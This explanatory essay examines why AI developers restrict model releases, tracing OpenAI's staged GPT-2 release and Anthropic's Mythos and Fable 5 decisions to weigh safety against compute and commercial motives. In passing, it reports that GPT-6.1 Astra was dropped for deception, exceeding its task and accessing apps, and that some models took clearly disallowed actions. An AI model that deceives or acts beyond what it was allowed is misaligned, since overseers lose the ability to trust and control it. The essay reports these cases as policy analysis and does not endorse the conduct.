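# How AI developers explain restricted model releases, and what they should disclose

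## Restricted releases and the reasons developers give

A release decision is a company's choice of who may use a finished AI model, how much of it they may use, and when. Commercial models usually get general availability, which means anyone who signs up and pays any charge can use them. A restricted release gives access to fewer people, or to less of the model. The term covers a withheld model, which the developer finishes but offers to no outsiders; a staged release, which expands in steps by model size, user group or feature; and partner-only access, for organisations that the developer or a government has approved.

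Developers usually explain why they have restricted a model, and they often cite safety. But a restriction that keeps a dangerous tool from criminals may also serve the developer's business interests, by easing the load on overloaded servers or keeping a method from rivals. Outsiders see only the announcement, not the internal discussions, so they have trouble telling which of these reasons mattered.

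### From fully closed to fully open

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out a commonly used scale with six levels of release, based on systems that developers had publicised between 2018 and 2022. At the most closed level, nobody outside the developer can access any part of the system, and outsiders may not know that it exists. Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's language model Gopher were at this level, although their developers had announced them. The second level is gradual or staged release, in which the developer uses the time between stages to watch for abuse and study possible harms.

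The middle of the scale covers how people reach the model. With hosted access, they use it through a simple interface on the developer's servers, as they do with ChatGPT. An application programming interface, or API, lets customers' software send requests to the model. Outsiders can study more of its behaviour through an API than through hosted access, and the developer can still track use, cap it and cut people off. If a model is downloadable, people can copy its weights, the learned numbers that make it work, to their own machines. With a fully open system, they can also get everything else, including the training data. BigScience, a network of more than 1,000 researchers, built the language model BLOOM this way.

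Solaiman treats gating, which means admitting only selected people, as a separate choice that a developer can combine with hosted, API or downloadable access. Gating works poorly for downloads, because one approved user can pass the weights to anyone. Plans to delay the release of weights can also fail. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, intending to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. Much of the case for caution is that a developer can widen a narrow release later but cannot recall weights once they are out. The case against caution is that closed systems concentrate power in a few rich companies and keep independent researchers from auditing the systems.

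Developers can also withhold more than access to the model. Solaiman distinguishes access from the material outsiders need to analyse risks, such as evaluation results and records of the training data, and from the material they would need to build a copy, such as training code. A developer may open a chatbot to the public while releasing almost none of this material.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) still begins from this scale, alongside "structured access", Shevlane's term for offering a model's abilities through an interface that the developer controls and can shut off. Recent launches, though, tend to fall at several points on the scale at once. In September 2026 OpenAI offered GPT-6 Astra first to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying ChatGPT customers and API developers within days. It kept the model's most powerful cybersecurity abilities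 for a small group of trusted testers, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). This combined partner-only access, a staged release and a limit on one feature. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared the launch to the restricted release of Mythos by Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival.

### Who decides

In nearly all cases the developer decides how to release a model. Solaiman found no standards body with authority over releases and wrote that the organisations building the systems largely decide for themselves. Within a company, senior leaders tend to make the decision. Amazon's safety framework, its published policy on which risks call for which safeguards, is one example. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes its rule that senior leadership reviews the report on a model's safeguards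 "as part of a go/no-go decision". Those leaders are also responsible for revenue. The same evaluation found that several stakeholders are involved in the reviews, but it found no clear mention of anyone whose job is to advise and challenge management.

Some critics think developers should not be the ones to decide on restrictions. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes that regulators, not developers, administer the tiers of access. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI for deciding not to release a model but objected that a private company should not make that decision. Governments sometimes ask for or order restrictions, but developers usually decide for themselves, so outsiders usually have to rely mainly on the developer's own account of its decision.

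### Kinds of reason, and where to find them

The reasons that developers give, or might give, fall into six kinds.

- Misuse by other people: OpenAI limited access to GPT-6 Astra's strongest cybersecurity abilities after judging that the model could potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems.
- Misbehaviour by the model itself: OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October 2026, because it was more prone to deception than earlier models and likelier to exceed its task, according to the company's head of safety systems, whom Jackson cites.
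- Shortage or cost of computing power: OpenAI stopped taking new subscribers to a $200 plan in September 2026 while it added capacity, as Osmonbekov reported in *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups* (2026).
- Competition: a developer keeps its training code private so that rivals cannot copy the model.
- A government's request: an agency asks for a few weeks to test a model before the public gets it, and the developer agrees.
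- Reputation: a company holds back an image generator that works well but now and then produces pictures it would not want to see under its name.

The reason for a restriction suggests when it will end. A restriction caused by a shortage of computing power ends when the new servers arrive. ABC News' *China's new AI model halts new subscriptions as demand swamps capacity* (2026) reports that new subscriptions to the Chinese model Kimi K3 were suspended in July 2026 because of such a shortage. A restriction based on fear of misuse should ease once defenders have prepared or safeguards have improved, though it is hard to tell when that has happened. A restriction made for competitive reasons may last as long as the competition does.

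Restricting public access only partly addresses the risk that a model will misbehave on its own. In a 2026 post on the preparations for Astra, OpenAI listed unauthorised actions by the model as a risk that exists "even in the absence of a malicious user" and applies to internal development as well as outside use. The company had paused some of its training for two weeks to harden its own infrastructure after an incident involving Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models.

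Developers publish these reasons in several kinds of document. The launch post is the most visible and the most likely to also serve as advertising. A system card, which reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards, is more detailed, and the developer may revise it after the launch. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and amended it six days later, adding among other things that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting. A safety framework gives reasons in advance by stating the conditions under which the developer would restrict a release. In a comment to the NTIA, a US agency that advises on telecommunications policy, OpenAI (2024) described its framework as a commitment not to deploy systems with "High" or "Critical" risk unless safeguards could reduce it to "Medium".

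Other reasons come out in interviews and press reports. The public learned from *The Wall Street Journal* why OpenAI had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, and Gangwar relayed the story in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026). Filings to investors are another place to look, because investors want to know what might hurt the business, such as a shortage of servers or a strong rival.

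The audience can affect which reasons a developer gives, but some statements contain more than one kind. In the same comment to the NTIA, OpenAI said it had released the language model GPT-3 only through an API in 2020 because selling access would help pay for its research and an API would make it easier to respond to misuse. Developers have left many release decisions unexplained. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023), in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored ten large developers on 100 points of disclosure and found that most did not explain how or why they had made certain release decisions. They also observed that companies often defend secrecy about their models by arguing that disclosure would both weaken their market position and endanger society.

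### Stated rationale, motive and justification

People arguing about restricted releases often confuse three things that need different evidence. The stated rationale is the reason a developer gives in public. The motive is the developer's actual reason for the decision. The justification is whatever would make the decision a good one, regardless of the motive.

A hypothetical case shows the difference between a restricted release and the reason given for it. A company called Halden builds a model that is good at finding security flaws in software. It gives only thirty banks access to the model and says publicly that criminals would otherwise use it to break into computers.

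Suppose leaked board minutes later show that Halden's directors never discussed criminals and restricted the model because they had only enough servers for thirty large customers. Independent testers then conclude that the model would have given criminals a great deal of help. Halden's stated reason, the risk of criminal use, justifies the restriction even though it played no part in the company's decision.

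The directors might instead have feared criminals and said so, only for testers to find that free tools already do everything the model can. The company would then have been honest about its motive, but the motive would not justify the restriction. Or the directors might have had good cause to fear criminals but told the public that the servers were full, because they did not want to advertise what the model could do. Their motive would then justify the restriction, but their stated rationale would be false.

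A leaked memo about profits therefore does not show that a model was safe to release. Nor does a frightening test result show that the developer restricted the model because of it. Anybody can read the stated rationale, but an outsider who wants to learn the motive needs some view of the company's deliberations, or conduct from which to infer them. Assessing the justification requires facts about the model, the tools already in circulation and the people likely to use both. A critic with evidence only about motive or only about justification can still make a sound criticism of the one that evidence concerns. The first well-known dispute over a restricted language model was about this distinction.

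### GPT-2 in 2019

That dispute began on 14 February 2019 with OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019). OpenAI was then a research laboratory and had no product to sell until the GPT-3 API a year later. It had trained a language model, GPT-2, to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and could continue a prompt in prose that stayed coherent for a page or more. On familiar subjects, about half of its attempts were reasonable. It also made odd mistakes, such as describing fires burning under water.

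OpenAI feared that people would use such a model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate abusive posts, spam and phishing. It withheld the weights, training code and dataset, and instead released a much smaller version of the model, code for generating text and a technical paper. It called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure".

The announcement was more tentative than its reputation suggests. OpenAI wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It accepted that other researchers could reproduce the work, and claimed only that the restriction would initially reduce how many did and give the field time to talk. It promised to discuss the strategy again in six months, but it gave no exit condition, meaning a stated circumstance in which it would lift or widen the restriction.

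The press reported that research had become "too dangerous to release", a phrase quoted in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. The Gradient also published a defence of the restriction, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, which rejected the comparison with Photoshop, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

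The most careful criticism came later that month from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group. The EFF objected to how OpenAI had explained and handled its decision to withhold the model, but left open whether the decision was right. OpenAI had published a bullet-point list of general risks without a rigorous assessment of them. It had let a few journalists use the full model before the launch, and one resulting headline read "Brace for the robot apocalypse". It had not given researchers the same access, so nobody independent could judge how capable the model was or work on remedies for the harms that OpenAI had named.

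The EFF also criticized the phrase "responsible disclosure". In computer security, the term describes a researcher who finds a flaw, tells the vendor and keeps quiet until the vendor has patched it, after which publication always follows. OpenAI had no vendor to tell, because the weakness was people's readiness to believe what they read, and it had set no date or plan for a full release. The EFF argued that delay might even make things worse, since powerful institutions could rebuild the model while everyone else remained ignorant of it. It asked OpenAI to give academics the full model and to consult more widely before making such decisions.

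The EFF in effect accused OpenAI of offering a rationale without the evidence needed to make it a justification. That accusation is hard to dispute on the record as of February, because OpenAI had named the harms but had not estimated how likely they were or how much GPT-2 would add to what a spammer could already do.

In May OpenAI changed its approach and adopted what it called a staged release, publishing a family of models one at a time, from smallest to largest, so that people could assess each one before the next came out. The table lists the four stages. Accounts differ on the sizes of the smaller models because OpenAI at first miscounted the parameters, as it explained in its code repository.

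| Stage, 2019 | Parameters | What else OpenAI provided |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million (announced as 117 million) | Sampling code and a technical paper |
| May | 355 million (announced as 345 million) | A dataset of GPT-2 outputs; the two larger models for selected partners |
| August | 774 million | A technical report and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | Code and a tool for detecting GPT-2's text |

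MIT Technology Review described the May announcement as a revision of OpenAI's stance, which is consistent with the February post's lack of any plan for a series of releases. The company also began to disclose the factors it was weighing, which included how easily different users could get coherent text from each size of model, how soon others were likely to replicate it, any signs of abuse and the strength of demand for beneficial uses.

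By August, OpenAI could report that researchers at Cornell University had shown people news articles written with GPT-2, and that 72 per cent of one group judged them credible, against 83 per cent for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked out some of the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would, so the figure reflects the model with human help. Automatic detectors were accurate in the low to middle 90s per cent, while OpenAI thought that a working system might need 99.9 per cent or more. Partners at three other institutions were studying extremist use of the model, its biases and how to detect altered versions of it. This time OpenAI gave something close to an exit condition. It planned to release the full model within a few months unless a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, changed its mind.

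The August report also bears on the EFF's warning about replication. More than five groups had told OpenAI that they had reproduced GPT-2, so the ability to build it had indeed spread within half a year. Yet no one had publicly released a full-size model, and some teams that could have done so, including Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI, had chosen staged releases of their own. The delay gained time, as OpenAI had hoped, partly because other groups decided to hold back too.

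OpenAI released the full model in November and reported five findings. People found its output convincing, but only slightly more so than the previous size's, with credibility scores of 6.91 and 6.72 out of 10. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies. Detection remained difficult, and OpenAI's own tool had a detection rate of about 95 per cent. The field needed standards for studying bias. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although it said it could not know of every threat. Other developers had released larger models since August, but OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to provide a complete test case.

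The finding that people remember, about misuse, is less conclusive than it seems. For nine months the public had only the smaller models, so the lack of visible abuse could mean that the fear was exaggerated, that the restriction worked, or that nobody was looking in the right place. The credibility scores are better evidence, but on a narrower point. By that measure, going from 774 million parameters to 1.5 billion added little danger, and holding back the full model any longer would have achieved little.

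The staged release answered part of the EFF's complaint. Selected researchers got the full model from May, and a detailed analysis followed in August, six months after the claims it was meant to support. Other academics had to wait until November. OpenAI returned to the analogy with responsible disclosure in its 2024 comment to the NTIA, this time for models that could help attackers break into computer systems. The developer of such a model might first warn the operators of critical infrastructure or give them early access, so that they could repair their defences. In this case, unlike with GPT-2, someone can fix the flaw, which gives the developer a reason to end the delay.

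OpenAI's later descriptions of the episode are tidier than the documents of the time. In its 2024 comment, the company said that it chose a staged release when it first faced the question, and published the full weights once it had observed no significant misuse. The comment omits that the February decision was uncertain and included no further stages. In 2025, Miles Brundage, a co-author of the original announcement and later a policy lead at OpenAI, publicly accused the company of "rewriting history" about GPT-2 in its new post on safety, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (2025). Brundage was concerned about future releases, arguing that the post tilted the company towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, a standard of proof that nobody could have met for GPT-2 in February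 2019.

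## Safety and commercial reasons in the same decision

When OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, it had no product to sell, and its critics argued mainly about whether it had shown the model to be dangerous. Companies that restrict models today have paying customers, crowded servers and investors, so critics also ask what part money played. An outsider learns little from knowing that a decision had mixed motives, meaning both safety and commercial ones, because the two can combine in quite different ways.

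### How two motives combine

Suppose the directors of Halden, the invented company that gave only thirty banks its model for finding security flaws, feared that criminals would misuse the model and were also short of servers. Either reason may have been enough on its own, so that they would have restricted a dangerous model even with servers to spare, or a harmless one because servers were short. Or they may have needed both reasons, because they thought the danger alone too slight to justify losing sales and could have managed the shortage alone with a waiting list. Or one reason may have been decisive and the other only a welcome benefit. For example, the directors might have restricted the model because of the danger alone and been pleased that this also eased the load on their servers.

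Readers can distinguish these cases by asking whether the developer would have restricted the model if it had not been dangerous, and whether it would have done so if the restriction had brought no commercial gain.

| Case | Restricted without the danger? | Restricted without the commercial gain? |
|---|---|---|
| Either reason would have sufficed | Yes | Yes |
| Only the two together sufficed | No | No |
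| Safety did the work, commercial gain was welcome | No | Yes |
| Commercial gain did the work, safety was welcome | Yes | No |

A critic needs both answers. From the fact that Halden would have restricted even a harmless model, a critic cannot conclude that its concern about criminals played no part in the decision, because that would also be true if either reason alone had been enough. A yes in the right-hand column means that safety was enough by itself, which is probably what most people want to know when they ask whether a company meant what it said.

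The questions also apply separately to each feature of a restriction. A company might withhold a model from the public because of the danger, then decide who gets access, what to charge and when to widen access largely for business reasons.

Outsiders can seldom test whether a developer would have restricted a model for commercial reasons alone, because a release decision happens once and nobody can repeat it with the danger removed. Danger and commercial interest also tend to rise together, because a more capable model is often more useful to attackers, more expensive to run and more worth copying. The deliberations are private, and executives who had two good reasons may never have asked themselves which they would have acted on alone. Outsiders can usually do no better than look for a moment when one reason changes and the other does not. Anthropic's handling of its Mythos models in 2026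 includes such a moment and left an unusual amount of written evidence.

### Anthropic's stated reasons for restricting Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model to date, and said it would not offer the model to the public. Its *System Card* (2026) explains the decision in three places, each time a little differently. The abstract attributes it to the model's "large increase in capabilities", without singling any out. The introduction describes the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws and says the decision is "largely due to these capabilities". The account of the release process reports that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. "Based on these findings", it continues, Anthropic chose a small number of partners to put cyber defence first.

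By writing "largely", Anthropic made a claim that internal records could disprove, for example by showing that cost had mattered more than cyberattacks. Anthropic also conceded that something else contributed, but did not name it. That other reason could be commercial, or it could equally be another safety concern. The same document describes rare cases in which Anthropic's models took clearly disallowed actions, and Anthropic had held a 24-hour internal review before it let its staff use an early version widely. There may also have been no other significant reason, because careful writers use "largely" out of habit. The word is therefore weak evidence of an undisclosed commercial motive, though Anthropic could have removed the doubt with one more sentence.

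The other two wordings are also incomplete. An increase in "capabilities" could cover almost any reason for caution. The account of the release process is the most specific, but it explains the decision to give defenders the model better than the decision to withhold it from everyone else.

Anthropic says in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". That policy is its voluntary safety framework for catastrophic risks. Under it, the company assessed whether Mythos Preview could help people make known or new chemical or biological weapons, act against its developer's intentions, or greatly speed up research in sensitive fields. It concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. It expected the risk from new chemical and biological weapons to stay low even if it released the model to everyone, though with substantial uncertainty. It covered cyberattacks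 in a separate part of the document.

In the footnote, Anthropic acknowledged that its safety policy did not require the restriction, which was therefore discretionary. That leaves open what standard the company applied instead, how great a cyber danger must be before it keeps a model off the market, and what it weighed against that danger. Readers cannot check the decision against a threshold published in advance, as they could have if the policy had required it. The footnote is mixed evidence of motive. A company looking for an excuse would have found it convenient to cite its safety policy, so the disclaimer counts in favour of Anthropic's candour. But cost and competitive advantage can also influence a discretionary decision more easily.

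Anthropic's launch post gave an exit condition of a kind, which the programmer Willison (2026) quotes in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it wanted users eventually to have models of the same class. It first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it intended to test them on a less risky Opus model. It seems to have kept to this plan, since Paath's *Claude Mythos Preview & Project Glasswing* cites Anthropic's announcement that Claude Opus 4.7 was its first model with automatic blocks on high-risk cyber uses. The condition was more definite than anything OpenAI offered in February 2019, although Anthropic gave no date and did not specify how good the safeguards had to be. The condition also concerned safety alone,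 whereas an earlier draft had included one about cost.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes the programme through which the partners received the model. Eleven organisations joined at launch: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the chip designers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network-equipment maker Cisco, Apple, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Under its terms, all of them could use the model only for cybersecurity work. Anthropic promised to share what it learned with the rest of the industry.

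The price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. A token is a piece of text about the length of a short word. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits so that partners could do much of the work for free. It also set aside $4 million for donations to groups that secure open-source software. By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was admitting about 150 more organisations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

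The list of partners is poor evidence of motive. An AI company choosing purely for defence would have picked many of these organisations, because they run or maintain much of the software that everyone else depends on, but so would one choosing the customers it most wanted. The limit on use is better evidence, because a company trying to earn as much as possible from Apple or JPMorganChase would have let their staff use its best model for everything, which Anthropic's terms did not allow.

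### Scarce and expensive computing power

The best evidence for a commercial reason comes from Anthropic itself. The public first learned of Mythos in March through a data leak, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026). Anthropic had accidentally exposed an unpublished blog post, which The Information quoted in part in *Anthropic's Success Sparks Server Crunch*. In the post, Anthropic called Mythos "a large, compute-intensive model" that was "very expensive" to serve, and wrote that it would have to become "much more efficient before any general release".

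Anthropic wrote those words for its own announcement, before anyone had accused it of using safety as an excuse to hide a shortage. They show that cost was an obstacle to releasing Mythos publicly, separate from the model's hacking abilities, but not that it was the main obstacle. The company may also have changed its mind between the draft and the launch. But none of the three explanations in the system card mentions the expense, so people who read only that document would not have known that it was a consideration.

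Anthropic was also short of capacity for the models it already sold. Its annualised sales had more than doubled to $19 billion in the first two months of 2026. The Information reported that its services had become less reliable as servers failed to keep up.

In *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*, an article in his newsletter Stratechery, the analyst Ben Thompson used these facts to give the fullest commercial explanation. AI companies run their chips around the clock in any case, so the real cost of serving a model is what the same chips could have earned doing something else. Microsoft had told investors much the same about its cloud business, which would have grown faster if the company had not kept new chips for its own products. If Anthropic had opened Mythos to everyone, especially subscribers who pay a flat monthly fee, it would have had to take capacity from customers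 it was already struggling to serve.

Thompson saw a second advantage. Competitors can train a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one, which is called distillation. Anthropic had accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges for this purpose. A model open only to approved partners is much harder to copy that way, and a developer without close imitators can charge more. Thompson suspected that Anthropic had motives besides security, but he still thought the restriction was justified and supported Project Glasswing. He argued that if Mythos was not a serious security threat, some later model would be, so it made sense to find and fix flaws early.

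OpenAI took up the same explanation within days. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) reported a memo in which OpenAI boasted of adding capacity faster than Anthropic. According to The Edge Singapore, OpenAI cited Thompson's suggestion that a shortage of computing power may have affected the Mythos decision. Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* reports that the memo put OpenAI's capacity at 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 and estimated Anthropic's at 1.4. The memo adds little evidence about the motive for the Mythos decision, because OpenAI was courting investors, estimating a rival's capacity from outside, and repeating an analyst who, like OpenAI, had no inside knowledge of the decision.

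A shortage could explain why Anthropic rationed Mythos, but not why it limited access to an approved list of defenders and banned other uses. The company could have rationed it without either restriction by selling access to anyone at a price high enough to hold demand down, leaving the model out of its flat-rate plans, or putting customers on a waiting list.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also described the shortage as temporary in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), an interview that Bloomberg published in June. He said that the company had planned for its computing needs to grow tenfold in a year, but revenue then more than tripled in a single quarter. He also said that more chips were available to anyone with the demand to pay for them, and that getting them "might just take a month or two". Amodei had a strong incentive to reassure customers, but if he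 was right, a lack of servers could explain a delay of a few months but not a much longer restriction.

### Did the restriction cost Anthropic money?

Defenders of the decision can point to forgone revenue as evidence that the company acted on its safety concerns. According to the summary published with the transcript of the same interview, Amodei thinks withholding Mythos hurt Anthropic commercially. But Amodei is an interested party, and the summary doesn't give an amount for the loss.

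Thompson's argument also makes the loss harder to estimate. If every chip already has a paying customer, a company that withholds a new model loses only the difference between what the new model would have earned on those chips and what the old models earn on them. For Mythos, at $125 per million tokens of output, that difference might have been large, or nothing if the model used enough computing power per token. An outsider would need to know what each model costs to run, and Anthropic has not published that.

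The usage credits are also weak evidence of Anthropic's reasons. Their full value of $100 million is about 0.5% of the company's annualised sales as of the end of February, and credits usually cost a seller less than their face value. They let organisations with little money take part, but Anthropic could easily afford them.

### Publicity and enterprise sales

Other critics thought that Anthropic restricted Mythos partly to advertise it. Big Technology's *Anthropic's Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI's Spud Next?* asked whether "most dangerous" had become another way of saying "most powerful", and noted that OpenAI also planned to limit a cybersecurity product to a small group. Thompson compared Anthropic to the boy who cried wolf, but added that the wolf does eventually come in that story. Willison defended the restriction but also said that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great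 way to build buzz".

Mythos drew attention to Anthropic. In late May, the Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Latest AIs Are Making Customers Uneasy* that Mythos had made Amodei hard to catch sight of. Anthropic had arranged for him to meet 50 heads of large European companies at a mansion in Oxfordshire, though he cut short the rest of his trip. Such attention is very good publicity for a company that sells mainly to other businesses.

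But a company can benefit from a decision without having made it for that reason. A company that wanted attention and a company alarmed by its own test results would both have issued a loud warning, so an observer cannot tell from the warning which kind of company issued it. Willison thought the alarm was well founded. He found that one of the flaws described by an Anthropic researcher was in 27-year-old code in the operating system OpenBSD, whose maintainers had patched it two weeks before the launch. Bloomberg's editorial *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026) called Anthropic's conduct "exactly the kind of public-spirited process" that one would hope for. It credited the company for briefing the government and publishing a detailed system card as well as for withholding the model. These are good reasons to think the restriction was justified, but they bear on motive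 only indirectly, by making it more believable that people inside Anthropic were worried.

The enterprise-sales explanation is that Anthropic used scarce access to win over its most valuable customers. Thompson described the partners as companies with "a high capacity and willingness to pay", and Amodei told Bloomberg that business customers care about trust and long relationships, which early access to an exclusive tool would presumably strengthen. But Anthropic restricted use to cybersecurity work and gave places to open-source maintainers, who are not lucrative customers. It also had to refuse every company not on the list, and those companies could go to OpenAI instead. Winning over large customers was probably a welcome effect of the programme, but little on the record suggests that Anthropic designed it for that purpose.

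### The release of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public. It explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that its safeguards were now "robust enough for a general release". Separate AI systems called classifiers screen for requests about cyberattacks and most requests about biology and chemistry, and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Participants in an outside bounty programme had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal method of defeating the safeguards and had not found one.

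The speed of the change invited suspicion. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic released a public version less than three months after judging that no existing safeguards were sufficient. Fortune noted that the launch came just over a week after the company had confidentially filed to sell its shares on the stock market. A company preparing to go public has an obvious interest in selling its best model widely. Anthropic itself wrote that it wanted to release Fable 5 "as soon as we could", and that it had accepted overly broad safeguards to do so.

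Anthropic can fairly reply that it did what it had said in April it would do, which was to develop safeguards, test them on a lesser model, and then release. But the other condition, the one in the leaked draft, had apparently changed over the same weeks. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, two-fifths of the price of Mythos Preview. A price cut that large suggests, though it doesn't prove, that Anthropic had made the model cheaper to run. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5 was still twice the price of Opus 4.8. Because better safeguards and apparently lower costs arrived together, we can't tell from the general release which of them Anthropic had been waiting for.

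A second launch on the same day is more revealing. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some of the safeguards lifted, and Anthropic sold both at the same price. It sold Fable 5 to anyone but restricted Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners, with plans to add some biology researchers. The two should cost about the same to serve, so a shortage of computing power cannot explain why Anthropic restricted only one. This is about as close as an outsider can get to running the counterfactual test, because the commercial factor stayed the same and Anthropic restricted the more dangerous version.

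The shortage led to a separate restriction, and Anthropic openly said why. Customers who paid by use got full access to Fable 5 from the first day. Subscribers on most paid plans had it at no extra cost only until 22 June, after which they would need to buy credits until "sufficient capacity" allowed Anthropic to restore it to their plans. One would expect a company to ration a model in roughly this way if it were expensive but not dangerous. The restriction also makes it likely that capacity was at least as tight in April, when the model of this class was priced two and a half times as high.

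The comparison between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows only that Anthropic would restrict a model for safety when it could sell nearly the same thing to everybody. By June, keeping the unguarded version from the public cost the company very little, because Fable 5 performed just as well in more than 95 per cent of sessions. In April it had no guarded version to sell, so the same choice may have been harder. Anthropic has at least been consistent since then, apart from an interruption when a government order suspended both models. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that in September the company made Fable 5.1 generally available and kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* limits that model to approved cyber defenders and life scientists. If Anthropic had wanted only publicity, it could have dropped the restriction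 once the headlines stopped.

Two of the limits on Fable 5 are harder to classify as either safety or commercial measures. Its classifiers also look for attempts at distillation. Anthropic says a copied model could spread dangerous abilities without safeguards, but preventing copies also protects the company's prices, as Thompson had already explained. At launch, if someone used Fable 5 for work on building frontier language models, Anthropic also weakened its answers without telling the user. In the system card, which Thompson quotes in Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, Anthropic wrote that it feared speeding up other developers who might lack adequate safeguards. It added in the same passage that its terms of service already forbade customers to build competing models with Claude. It expected the measure to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic.

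*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* recounts that people throughout the AI community objected. Anthropic soon agreed to hand such requests to Opus 4.8 and tell the user. The counterfactual test hardly works on a measure like this, because the danger Anthropic described was that its competitors would build powerful models, and imagining those competitors gone also removes the danger.

### How the motives probably combined

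The record on Mythos Preview supports a tentative answer to both questions. Anthropic would probably have restricted the model for a time even without the danger, because it had written that the model must become much more efficient before a general release, and it could not fully serve its existing customers. It would probably also have restricted the model without the shortage. It confined its partners to defensive work, which a shortage gave it no reason to do, and it kept restricting the unguarded version after it had the capacity to serve the guarded one to the public. Either reason would therefore probably have been enough to keep Mythos Preview from general release in April, but safety better explains the form of the restriction and how long it has lasted.

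The second answer is less secure, because most of the evidence for it dates from June or later. It is possible that neither reason alone would have been enough to restrict Mythos in April. If Mythos had been cheap to run, Anthropic might have released it that spring with rougher safeguards, given how eager it was to release Fable 5 a few weeks later. Board minutes, forecasts of server capacity, or successive drafts of the launch post could settle this, but apart from the phrases that leaked, none of these is public. Outsiders also cannot tell how much each reason mattered, and Anthropic did not specify this when it wrote "largely".

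Better records might not settle every case of this kind. By June, Thompson had concluded that Anthropic sincerely believes its safety arguments and that its policies also happen to be "great for business". Amodei told Bloomberg that he had chosen a business model that fits the company's values, so that hard choices between the two come up less often. If both men are right, Anthropic will seldom face a decision in which safety and profit clearly conflict, so outsiders will have few chances to learn which it puts first.

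## False, exaggerated and missing reasons

Inventing a reason, exaggerating a real one and leaving one out are different faults. Critics who doubt a developer's reasons often accuse it of lying when their evidence shows only that it left something out. For instance, Anthropic's leaked draft on the cost of serving Mythos revealed a reason that was missing from the system card, but it did not show that the company had invented its fear of cyberattacks.

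### Pretext, exaggeration and omission

A pretext is a stated reason that did not influence the developer's decision and hides one that did. A developer exaggerates when it gives a real reason but overstates the danger or how much the danger influenced the decision. An omission leaves out a reason that mattered, or leaves people unaware that a restriction exists.

Suppose that Halden, the invented company with thirty banks as customers, restricted its model's release when it was short of servers. If its directors had not considered criminals at all but publicly gave them as the reason, the explanation was a pretext. If they worried a little about criminals and much more about servers, but said the threat of crime had forced them to restrict the release, they exaggerated. If both worries were serious and they mentioned only criminals, their explanation was true but incomplete.

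Pretext is the hardest charge to prove because a critic has to show both that another reason influenced the developer's decision and that the stated reason played no part. This usually requires internal records. To prove omission, a critic only has to show that another reason mattered. Evidence that a restriction benefits the developer commercially doesn't show that the benefit was a reason for it.

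Safety-washing is a broader term for presenting conduct as safer, or more motivated by safety, than it is. A developer can do this through a pretext, an exaggeration or a well-chosen omission. It can also safety-wash without restricting anything, for example by advertising a safeguard it knows is weak.

A developer that honestly overrated a danger is not safety-washing. OpenAI's caution about the largest GPT-2 model may have been such a mistake, since people found its output only slightly more convincing than that of a model half its size. The mistake can become safety-washing if a developer keeps citing the danger after learning that it is small.

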